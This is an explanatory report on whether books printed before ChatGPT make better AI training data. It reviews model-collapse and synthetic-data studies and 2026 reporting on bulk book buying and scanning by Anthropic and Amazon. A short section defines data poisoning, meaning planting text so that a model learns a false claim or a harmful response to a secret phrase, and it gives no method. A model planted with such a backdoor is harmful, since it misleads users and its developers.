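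The developer could get a cleaner collection by buying books printed before ChatGPT existed. The book-data firm ISBNdb has used this as a selling point for pre-2022 books.

### What a date before November 2022 guarantees

A book printed before 30 November 2022 cannot contain text from ChatGPT. It could contain text from an older system, such as GPT-2 or GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Some of their output reached the web, but very few people used them for publishing, and the two flagged pages in 20,100 suggest there was little such text. Visokay and colleagues used a cutoff of January 2022, almost a year earlier than the book trade's.

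Older kinds of automatic writing were also in use before ChatGPT. News organisations used software to fill in templates for weather and company-earnings reports, and translation programs produced large amounts of text. A text from before ChatGPT is very likely to be human, but a person may not have written every sentence.

The date also has to apply to the exact version of the text. A printed page doesn't change after printing, but a publisher can revise a 2015 title in 2024, and a print-on-demand company can replace the file between copies. Ebooks and web pages can change without any visible sign. An archived web page is safer because the archive records when it captured that version.

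A later publication date proves even less about whether a book was written with AI. Most of the genre-fiction ebooks published since 2023 had no detectable AI text, and many books that came out in 2023 were finished before ChatGPT was released.

### How much older text is left

New AI text dilutes the supply of human writing but doesn't remove what people had already written. Common Crawl's snapshots go back to 2008, and anyone can download them. At the archive's average of 1.59 billion usable page captures per snapshot, the 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 alone contain about 48 billion, although many are repeats. Developers have had access to this text for years, so the text's age gives no company an advantage over its rivals.

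Library scans are a second source of human writing. Google has scanned 40 million or more books, nearly all published before ChatGPT, but copyright and Google's agreements with libraries limit who can use the scans. Harvard's Institutional Books dataset made a small part of them available to others.

Subtracting Google's scans from the estimated 130 million books in the world leaves 90 million unscanned. The true number is lower if Anthropic and others have scanned some of these, and higher if Google scanned many titles twice. At 130,000 tokens each, 90 million books would contain about 12 trillion tokens.

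Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated when developers will run out of human text. Its first forecast, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2026, a date that *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) repeats. In 2024 the group revised its estimate of the usable stock of public human text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that the industry had already reached "peak data".

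Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Even if all of them had been text, they would equal only 15% of Epoch's central estimate. Dolezal and colleagues note that developers mostly use newly generated data in the later stages of training, so those stages also depend less on existing human writing.

Epoch's estimate covers public text, so it excludes unscanned books, but these would add only about 4%. Volume is a weak reason to buy them, and their careful editing and printing dates before ChatGPT are better reasons.

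## 2023 to 2026: what AI-written text does to models trained on it

A printing date before ChatGPT makes a book more valuable as training data only if AI-written text harms the models trained on it. The usual reason for thinking it does is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety. Researchers have demonstrated it mathematically and in small experiments, but mostly under conditions that AI developers can avoid. In studies from 2025 and 2026, training on a large share of AI-written text often improved a model, as long as the developer chose that text carefully and kept human text alongside it.

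### Collapse in a bell curve

The simplest case of model collapse uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Suppose a statistician measures the heights of 100 people from a population with an average height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. She fits a bell curve to the measurements by calculating their mean and variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. She then draws 100 invented heights from that curve, throws away the real ones, fits a new curve to the invented heights, and repeats the process.

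The variance tends to shrink each time. The standard method, maximum likelihood, measures how far the *n* samples lie from their own mean, which fits them better than the true mean does. The result is therefore slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With 100 samples, the expected loss of variance is 1% a round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance remains (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), giving a standard deviation of about 6 cm.

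A typical run ends below this average because a few unusually wide curves pull the average up. Half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance. If the statistician corrected the formula by dividing by *n* − 1, the average would stay constant, but a typical run would still end with little more than a third of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

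Rare cases disappear first. In the original population, about one person in 740 is taller than two metres. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 6 cm, only about one in 2.8 million is. The share of people between 160 and 180 cm has meanwhile risen from 68% to 90%, so anyone who checked only ordinary heights would see little wrong.

Rare words disappear in a similar way. If a word occurs once in a collection of a million words, a new collection of the same size, drawn at random with the same frequencies, has a 37% chance of missing it. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance is about one in 22,000. A model that only copies the frequencies in its data will never produce a word missing from that data. Language models lose words more gradually, because they give every token at least a tiny probability.

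Collapse can be extremely slow when the samples are large. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the spread of a bell curve approaches zero after roughly *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of samples per round, and the number of rounds before a model loses a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a simple model of word frequencies and concludes that, if that model is taken at face value, total collapse poses virtually no present threat.

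But developers would have reason to worry long before total collapse, so *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a set fraction of its original level.

### The experiment behind the worry

Shumailov and colleagues circulated a first version of their work in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and published it in *Nature* in July 2024. They took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token passage of the collection and had it generate the next 64 tokens. The generated text was as long as the original collection, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five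 times.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before training on the real articles and 34 after. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to about 54 to 62, which is still far better than 115. When every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

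The damage is clearer in the text the models produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To check whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but this made later models perform worse.

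The experiment was harsh in several ways. The researchers generated text with beam search, which favors the most probable continuation and so drops unusual wording that a model has learned. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse. The researchers also didn't remove faulty output, such as the text about jackrabbits, before training the next model, and OPT-125m was tiny even by 2023 standards. The test was gentle in one respect, because each generation started from a model that already performed well on the real articles, and the researchers thought collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

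Shumailov and colleagues thought early developers might have a "first mover advantage", because later ones could struggle without web text from before the mass adoption of language models or direct access to human writing. This conclusion supports the case for old books.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In the main version of that experiment, each new batch of AI text replaced all the earlier training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each batch to the existing data.

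| Model | Training text if each batch replaces the last | Training text if batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original text | Original text |
| 2 | Output of model 1 | Original text and output of model 1 |
| 3 | Output of model 2 | Original text and output of models 1 and 2 |

They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose over the rounds for every model size when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when new text was added to the old.

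Accumulation also gives later models more text, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers made the purely synthetic collections grow at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the result depended on keeping the original text.

They also worked out the expected error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows this error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle column, for growing collections of synthetic data only, is approximate.

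| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with a growing amount of synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds its own random error to the errors it inherits, so after *n* rounds the total is *n* times the first. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data. Its random error moves the fitted line a tenth as far, which adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total is

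1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

That limit still allows 64% more error than the first model had. In a separate experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost small details such as glasses.

TinyStories is also an odd choice of original text, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The experiment is good evidence that keeping a fixed starting collection protects models from collapse, but it cannot show that the collection has to be human-written.

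Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where the older human text is still available. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes many other studies in which adding to the original data, instead of discarding it, also kept the error bounded.

The danger is greater for subjects and languages with little text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little digital text may suffer earlier and more severely because they are rare in the training data. By that reasoning, an old book in one of these languages is a better purchase than another English paperback of any date.

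### Mixtures of human and AI text

Developers are more likely to train on a mixture of human and AI text than on AI text alone, and researchers have tested many such mixtures. In the largest study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for Meta. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues did similar work for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Three smaller sets of tests appear in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) and *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026).

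| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | AI-written share tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | 0% to 100% | About 30% worked best for rewritten web text |
| *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* | 410 million to 12 billion | 0% to 50% | The safe share rose with model size |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion and 6 billion | Up to 25% for the larger model | 12.5% worked best for the smaller model, 25% for the larger |
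| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 10% to 90% | Every share helped, and 60% to 80% worked best |
| *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* | 16 million to 51 million | 30%, 60% and 90% | Text from a weak model did more harm to larger models |

All five tested a single round of training on AI text, so they provide little evidence about what would happen over many generations. They are evidence against the idea that any amount of AI text in the training data is harmful. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 1% synthetic text caused a 124-million-parameter model to collapse, but they reject that result as a general rule.

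The results depended heavily on the kind of AI text. Some models were trained on web pages that a language model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers. Others were trained on textbook chapters that a language model had written from scratch, using only a few keywords from the web. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as web text alone. Rewritten text on its own was no better than web text, and the textbooks on their own were notably worse. For small models, the best share of textbook text was often below 5%.

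Their web text was unfiltered, so some of the rewritten version's benefit may have come from tidying up bad pages. Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger comparison, a well-known filtered web collection. Models trained on it averaged 13.8 across 12 tests, while those trained on the best mixtures averaged about 16.8.

They also found that AI-rewritten text worked less well alone than mixed with original text. Models trained only on web pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3, while those trained on half tutorials and half original web text scored 14.3. The original text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday reasoning. In another comparison, replacing half of a high-quality collection of human-written web text with AI-rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

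Web pages rewritten as questions and answers look a lot like exams, so some of these gains may come from practice with the test format, as the researchers acknowledge.

The findings on larger models conflict. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* and *Continually self-improving AI* suggest that bigger models can use a higher share of AI text. The larger model in the second study was trained on at most 25% AI text, so its best share may be higher still. Kang and colleagues found that larger models did slightly better with one-third rewritten text than with two-thirds. The small-model study found that the damage from 90% AI text grew with model size, at least with little or moderate training.

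The source of the text may explain part of this. That last study took its text from DistilGPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and a larger model can learn a bad source's mistakes more thoroughly. In a separate test from the same study, models trained on text from a better source and then on the real text beat models trained only on the real text.

### Why developers make synthetic text on purpose

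AI companies now produce far more synthetic text than any book collection contains. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for one family of models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, which alone equals about 50 million books.

A developer who makes synthetic text has several kinds of control that it lacks over AI text picked up from the web.

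AI-written text can start from human documents. A model asked to rewrite an encyclopedia article is given the facts, while one asked to write an article from a title has to supply them from memory and may invent some. For *It's All Training* (2026), the French AI company Pleias turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat otherwise identical models trained with the same amount of computing on English Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. Pleias's models did much less well on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

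Niklaus and colleagues got a far worse result from a 2025 version of SYNTH, which scored 10.0 against 13.8 for filtered web text. They tested models with a fill-in-the-blank format, while SYNTH trains a model to answer questions directly. That mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Pleias gave its comparison models extra training in answering questions. At the very least, the measured benefit of synthetic text depends heavily on how researchers test it.

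A developer can also check the text. For arithmetic, Pleias changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculated each answer. Checking a novel or a historical essay is much harder because no program can work out the right answer.

Variety needs deliberate effort too. Pleias found that a single large model kept producing similar questions even when the instructions changed, so it randomly varied the questions' type, difficulty, language and style. Niklaus and colleagues saw the same problem in maths exercises. Of 10,000 texts generated by the model Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word and punctuation. SmolLM2 often left its exercises unfinished, but they were varied and made better training data than Qwen 3's.

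Finally, the developer knows which text is synthetic and can choose how much of it to use. When AI text comes from the web, the developer may not know which model wrote it, what instructions the model had, whether anyone checked it, or how many other pages came from the same prompt. If the pages repeat an invented fact, each copy reinforces it during training.

Even so, not all accidental AI text is junk. Someone who gives a chatbot notes on a local football match and posts the result has done something similar to rewriting a human document. Developers also filter web text for quality, whoever wrote it. Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the recent rise in AI text came from poorly connected sites, which developers can leave out or use less.

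### Data poisoning

Sellers also argue that old print is preferable because it predates tools for data poisoning. Poisoning means planting text in a training collection so that a model learns something its developer did not intend, such as a false claim about a company or a harmful response to a secret phrase. Unlike model collapse, poisoning is deliberate, and the text can be human-written.

TechSpot, a technology news site, quoted an ISBNdb sales page that described pre-2022 books as "structurally clean of modern poisoning tools". The claim is reasonable but limited. An author in 1985 was not trying to corrupt a language model, nobody can alter a printed copy remotely, and a scanner does not pick up text hidden in a web page's code.

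But those protections come mostly from a text being in print, whatever its date. A 2024 hardback from an established publisher would also be a slow and expensive way to plant text. Archived web pages from 2015 also predate the same tools. An early date doesn't rule out manipulation either. Shumailov and colleagues point out that content farms and troll farms were misleading search engines and social networks long before chatbots.

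ISBNdb's page is also poor evidence that developers buy old books for this reason. 404 Media reported that the company later called the page "a test of market interest" and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

### What a guarantee of human authorship is worth

For most developers, a guarantee that a book is human-written is probably worth much less than its text, because they can avoid model collapse by keeping the human text they already have, including archived web pages from before 2022.

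Buying old books also does little to reduce the total amount of AI text in a large training run. Suppose a developer trains on ten trillion tokens, including one pass through a million books that contain 130 billion tokens. If the rest is web text and a tenth of it is AI-written, the web text contains about 987 billion AI-written tokens. Replacing a million recent books with a million old ones would remove at most 130 billion AI-written tokens, even if a chatbot had written all the recent books. If it had written 5% of their text, the reduction would be 6.5 billion tokens, or 0.065% of the run.

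The guarantee matters more to a developer that gives books extra weight, or that wants them for their prose. The mixture studies measured prediction error, factual knowledge and reasoning. None of them tested how well a model wrote, though better writing was one of Anthropic's main reasons for wanting books. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewritten text lacks some of the variety of natural writing, so a model trained on too much of it could score well on exams and still write dull sentences. A developer that wants to avoid a chatbot's style has a sensible reason to pay extra for books that no chatbot could have influenced.

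In 2024, engineers building Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public collection of web text, ran the closest thing to a before-and-after test. They trained two models on text from each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in snapshots made after early 2023, but models trained on the latest ones performed well. The engineers concluded that the AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped. They could not explain why some snapshots were much better than others, and they warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

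In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford reported in *Introducing talkie* that they had trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, with support from Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving. They compared it with an identical model trained on FineWeb. The model trained on old text did worse on average, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

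The two collections also differed in period, subject and quality of transcription, so this was not a test of AI contamination. It does show that guaranteed human authorship cannot make up for bad scanning. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of pre-1931 texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. For a developer buying very old books, scanning errors could easily matter more than the absence of AI text.

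Apparently nobody has published an experiment that compares books from before and after 2022. A fair one would match the two groups by genre, publisher, length and scan quality, train identical models on them, and have readers judge the models' prose. It would also have to separate the effect of AI-written text from that of newer facts, since a model trained on books from 2024 should know more about 2023 whether people or AI wrote them.

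## January to August 2026: the unsealed documents, the bulk orders and the buyers

In 2026, booksellers in several countries began to suspect that AI companies were buying up old books to get text that no chatbot had written. Court filings, shipping records and a hidden tracking device have since tied large purchases to Anthropic and Amazon. The plainest statement that AI developers should want books from before 2022 came from a data company that says it has never sold a book.

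### Why the court opened the record

Lawyers on both sides of *Bartz v. Anthropic* had filed much of their evidence with passages blacked out. On 15 January 2026, with the settlement awaiting final approval, Judge Martínez-Olguín ruled on nearly all the outstanding requests to keep those passages sealed. Under the rule she applied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal material closely related to the merits of a case. The party must list each passage, describe the harm from publishing it, and explain why a smaller redaction would not be enough.

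Early on, both sides had asked to seal far too much, which she called an "epidemic of oversealing". Alsup had refused all of those requests and then let the lawyers submit narrower ones.

She usually released a passage because she thought readers needed it to follow the dispute. The fair use arguments depended partly on how many books Anthropic had bought and what it did with them, so the public had to see at least the scale. Many of the figures were also old, and she doubted that rivals could still profit from them in an industry that "touts itself as flying at warp speed".

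Anthropic's lawyers failed to keep other passages sealed because their redactions were careless. In notes of meetings with finance staff, they had blacked out a word in some places and left it legible in others. They had redacted so much of the document "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025" that the judge released everything in it except the numbers. She wrote that the company had already had two chances to get its redactions right and "blew them both".

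She let Anthropic hide exact quantities and prices, along with parts of a purchase agreement, Turvey's testimony and a document titled "Panama Partnership". Some of the sealed figures involved other companies' confidential dealings with Anthropic. These gaps make it hard for a bookseller to check from the court record whether a particular order was Anthropic's.

The lawyers had until noon on 21 January to file the public versions of the documents. Martínez-Olguín told them not to file everything in one mass, so that class members would have "some shot at ever finding and reading them". The Washington Post published its account on 27 January.

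### Why Anthropic wanted secrecy

*Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (Goldin, 2026) reports that the planning document in which Anthropic wrote "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this" also said the project aimed to "destructively scan all the books in the world". *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?* (Bruggeman, 2026) says that phrase had people online thinking of *Fahrenheit 451* long before Gonzalez made the comparison.

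The quoted sentence gives no reason for the secrecy. Gonzalez infers that Anthropic expected a scandal. An exhibit that Martínez-Olguín lists as "Email re PR Risk" offers some support, since somebody had considered how the public might react, but the title doesn't show whether the worry was about cut-up books or pirated ones.

A company about to buy millions of used books also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, because sellers can raise their prices if they know a rich buyer wants almost everything. And in 2024 no court had yet ruled on the practice, so publicity might have brought a lawsuit sooner. Anthropic may have had all of these reasons, so its secrecy alone is weak evidence that it thought its conduct was indefensible.

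### The first bulk orders

Some shops were already receiving strange orders when the court unsealed the record. The Guardian interviewed a used-book dealer whose order for 6,000 books began in January, according to The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026). The buyer paid full price without asking for a discount, which the dealer said was not standard in the trade. Stuart Manley of Barter Books, in the north of England, told the BBC that he had seen nothing like these orders in 30 years. One of them equalled a normal week's sales, according to The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book*.

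The most detailed account comes from Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Used Books in Troy, New York. Edwards (2026) interviewed her for *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*, an article for the local news site Hell Gate. DuPont used to get one or two orders a month through Alibris, an online marketplace for used books. In March 2026, buyers with names such as "Green Parrot Project", "Blue Finch Project" and "Scan PB" began placing as many as 60 orders a day.

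The buyers mostly wanted obscure academic titles, such as *Commentaries on Theophrastus*, and split their purchases into individual orders, which wasted a great deal of packaging. DuPont thought they did this to hide where the books were going. When she raised her prices by 10%, the orders kept coming. A secretive bulk buyer would want to avoid such price increases.

The orders stopped after about two months. DuPont had earned around $38,000 after Alibris took its 20% commission, so the buyers had paid about $47,500. Even with 60 single-book orders every day, they would have paid an average of roughly $13 a book, and the true average was probably higher. She said the money let her keep her two assistants.

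Alibris told DuPont that the orders came from a new client and, when she pressed, admitted that it did not know where the books ended up. Alibris did not respond to Edwards. DuPont began to suspect an AI company after other booksellers told her about Project Panama, but nothing in her account connects the orders to Anthropic. The Hell Gate article's mention of Anthropic's project links to a 404 Media investigation of Amazon.

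Orders of this kind also reached Ireland and Germany. The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026), published on the same day as Gonzalez's essay, also reports that booksellers in Berlin were handling orders worth €10,000 to €50,000. Another Irish shop was asked for specialist titles, including guides to a government savings scheme from some 20 years ago. Few ordinary readers would want such a guide now, and a dealer would struggle to resell it.

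An American seller told 404 Media he was suspicious for a similar reason. Schools and libraries usually bought his specialised stock, but their budgets had been shrinking. Bulk buyers normally want books on one subject, but these books had little in common except that they all had ISBNs. In an excerpt on the blog skybrian-links, the reporter says he had seen no evidence connecting the sales to Anthropic or any other AI company.

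### ISBNdb's offer to AI companies

On 21 July 2026, 404 Media reported that ISBNdb was openly offering to supply AI developers with print books. The company had spent more than two decades selling data about books to shops, libraries and makers of reading apps. According to TechSpot, it now advertised orders of 1,000 to one million used books, which it would get from libraries, retailers and individuals.

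ISBNdb based its pitch on the quality and age of the text. It called books "curated, peer-reviewed, domain-specific human knowledge", which describes academic monographs better than most of a used bookshop's stock. beSpacific also quotes its claim that print from the "pre-LLM era", before large language models, was "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination", meaning AI-written text. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* quotes the company telling potential clients that "the optics problem is real", a reference to public relations.

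According to 404 Media, ISBNdb took the pages down nine days later and said publicly that it had never dealt in books and that no such service had existed. Reporters have not identified a customer or shipment that contradicts this. Companies sometimes advertise a product before building it to see whether anyone asks to buy it. The episode is good evidence of what ISBNdb thought AI developers would pay for, but it does not show that any of them paid.

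### 2077AI and Zoom Books

In the summer of 2026, Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, the Netherlands, received an email from a woman named Natalia, who said she was with a company called 2077AI. She wanted to place a "fairly large order" and attached a spreadsheet of 3,001 books identified by ISBN, asking him to match the titles, quote prices and estimate shipping costs to China. De Vries thought the email was spam because he deals in expensive old books and rarely sells more than one at a time by email.

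He later gave the email and spreadsheet to Fortune. Sataua (2026) reported in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* that most of the titles dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Routledge and Oxford University Press. The titles covered subjects from business and education to engineering and medicine. Several other Dutch antiquarian dealers had received the same request and ignored it.

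Natalia did not mention AI or explain what the books were for. 2077AI describes itself as a non-profit foundation in Singapore that builds open datasets and benchmarks, according to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026). Its request for 3,001 recent textbooks and monographs is documented, and it is reasonable to suspect that an organisation that builds datasets wanted them for their text. But 2077AI did not reply to Fortune's questions, and de Vries and the colleagues he described sold it nothing.

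The Canadian company Zoom Books did buy books, and booksellers in several countries received its orders at night. *Scandale IA* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, had already reported on 1 July the suspicion that the text was going to an AI developer. It also states that Anthropic had up to two million books cut and recycled. That figure matches the higher number in Anthropic's request to scanning contractors, which was a target, not a count of destroyed books.

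Local reporters in Germany and Switzerland described orders for highly specialised books that made little sense for collecting or resale. Zoom Books told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the purchases were part of its normal business of recycling and trading books. That is possible, because a dealer with enough warehouse space can wait years for the right buyer. But the statement would also be true if Zoom Books were selling the books to an AI company. It doesn't identify the final customer, and nobody has published a shipping record or invoice that does.

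### A tracking device in a box of books

404 Media identified one end customer by tracking the books. In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, another online marketplace. Marketplaces like this do not tell sellers who the buyer is. The seller ships the books to the marketplace's warehouse, where workers sort them and send them on.

The bookseller agreed to hide an Apple AirTag in one of the books. An AirTag is a $29 tracking tag that uses nearby iPhones to report its position, so its owner sees a series of locations with gaps between them. Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, described the route:

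1. The book left from an airport in California and next appeared near Milwaukee's airport in Wisconsin.
2. Later that day it reached a warehouse belonging to Trifinity, a distribution company in Kenosha, about 30 miles to the south. It stayed there for about two weeks.
3. It then went west, apparently by truck, and spent a night at a truck stop in Grand Junction, Colorado.
4. The next day it arrived at LAS8, an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas.

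Maiberg was puzzled at first because Amazon mostly uses LAS8 to print books to order. But GeekWire recounts that the AirTag was at the north end of the building, where a separate operation called VGT3 was based, according to workers on an employee forum. VGT3's logo, a tyrannosaur holding an open book, is painted at the entrance. The workers wrote that they received large shipments of books, scanned the barcodes, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

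The AirTag shows where one book from one order went, but not whether anyone cut it up. That claim depends on the employees' accounts.

#### Inside VGT3

The most useful of them is a worker who spoke anonymously to 404 Media for *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The worker unpacked boxes and put the books into plastic bins for the next team. The worker had heard that this team scanned barcodes to identify the books Amazon needed and to remove duplicates. Colleagues said that rejected books went back to the sellers, but the worker doubted this because people threw the books loosely into cardboard containers six or seven feet tall.

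The worker saw the later steps directly. At each cutting station, an operator slid a book under a guard, took their hands away and pressed a button to bring down the blade. Workers stacked the loose pages on carts, with cardboard between the books, then fed the pages into machines that resembled cash counters, and page images flashed on the screens. Afterwards the sheets went into a large box, so mixed up that nobody could have reassembled a book.

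There were 20 to 25 scanners. At the speed assumed earlier for a production scanner, about 205 books per shift, they could handle

20 × 205 = 4,100 books a day, or
25 × 205 ≈ 5,100 books a day.

Over six months of single shifts, that would be between 530,000 and 670,000 books, a little above the lower target Anthropic had set for its contractors. The machines would process the whole Biblio order in about two hours. A site like this needs a constant supply of books, and workers on the forum wrote that the site had run short earlier in 2026 and at one point had run out. Some worried that Amazon would close it.

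Many of Amazon's books were brand new when the worker started, while others looked like library discards. Boxes from London included University of London books and stapled papers presented to the British Parliament. There were also many German and Russian books, and pallets of Japanese ones, often still sealed in plastic.

#### What Amazon uses the scans for

Amazon neither confirmed nor disputed the account. A spokesperson told Maiberg that the company buys books commercially to help "develop and improve" what it offers its customers. Biblio did not respond to 404 Media.

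The statement confirms that Amazon buys books, but AI is only one possible reason. Managers at first told the VGT3 staff that the scans were for Kindle, Amazon's e-reader. The worker did not believe this, because selling an ebook requires the rights to it and buying a used copy does not provide them. The same objection applies to the print-on-demand business in the rest of the building. Amazon has also let shoppers search inside books for two decades, but GeekWire points out that this service uses files from publishers.

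Training a model is the best remaining explanation. It would account for the variety of subjects and languages, and Alsup's ruling gives an American company some legal protection for it. But the worker apparently learned about the AI purpose from someone else, and so is not an independent source for it. 404 Media states the AI purpose as fact in its headline, while GeekWire calls the evidence strong but circumstantial.

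Maiberg published his findings on 17 August 2026, a week after Gonzalez's essay, so Gonzalez could not have used them. They support Gonzalez's broader claim about "AI companies" and weaken any assumption that an unexplained order probably came from Anthropic.

### Working through lists of ISBNs

To explain the odd mixture of titles, booksellers theorized that AI companies were trying to scan every printed book by working through the list of ISBNs. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, Maiberg argues that the barcode scanning at VGT3 makes this theory more credible. One seller had also noticed that the very large orders never included the rarest books in stock, which have no ISBN.

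These facts show that the buyers use ISBNs to choose and sort books, but not that they want every ISBN. Any company ordering thousands of books through a marketplace, even one that wanted only chemistry textbooks, needs a way to match its list to the stock of hundreds of shops, and the ISBN is the obvious one. If its warehouse receives mixed boxes, it also has to check them for duplicates.

The known lists differ on this point. The mix at VGT3 fits an attempt to buy nearly everything, but 2077AI's spreadsheet looks selective because it has a narrow range of years and academic publishers. Anthropic aimed to scan all the books in the world, according to its planning document, but nobody has shown that the company worked through ISBNs in order.

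Buying by ISBN does affect which old books are at risk, because a pamphlet from 1790 has no number to order it by.

### What Anthropic says, and what it has bought since 2024

Anthropic answered questions about its purchases in July and August 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its data programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books, Sataua reported. The spokesperson also said Claude models train on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data that Anthropic generates itself. In the BBC's version of the statement, as relayed by The Next Web, none of the programmes "buy and destroy" such books. That wording doesn't rule out buying a rare book and keeping it, but the difference may have come from the reporters.

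The phrase "regular commercial markets" is broad enough to cover an order placed on Alibris under the name "Green Parrot Project." The statement is therefore consistent with Anthropic having placed some of the mystery orders or none of them.

Better evidence of Anthropic's recent buying comes from Asia. The South Korean book distributor Woongjin Booxen confirmed that it signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024 and supplied books in 2025, the Korean news agency Newsis reported (조, 2026, *美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?*). The distributor said it treated the deal as an ordinary export because AI training was not a familiar issue in 2024. It has since decided to refuse sales if the books could end up with AI companies.

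Trade databases show that Woongjin Booxen sent Better World Books 864 boxes of books and then another 744 in March 2025, 641 in July 2025 and 864 in June 2026. *AI企業が「図書ハンティング」…韓国語の書籍80トンがアンソロピックに渡る（1）*, from the Japanese edition of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo (中央日報), puts the total at about 80 tons over five purchases, or some 200,000 books. That is about as many new titles as South Korean publishers bring out in three years. The newspaper describes Better World Books as the company Anthropic hired to buy and deliver its books.

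The June 2026 shipment is the most important evidence for Washington Monthly's claim that Project Panama is cutting up books now. Woongjin Booxen confirmed only the 2025 deliveries, so the link between the later boxes and Anthropic depends on Better World Books' role as Anthropic's agent. Hundreds of boxes of new Korean books would be an odd purchase for Better World Books' own sales to the public, since it is an American second-hand bookseller.

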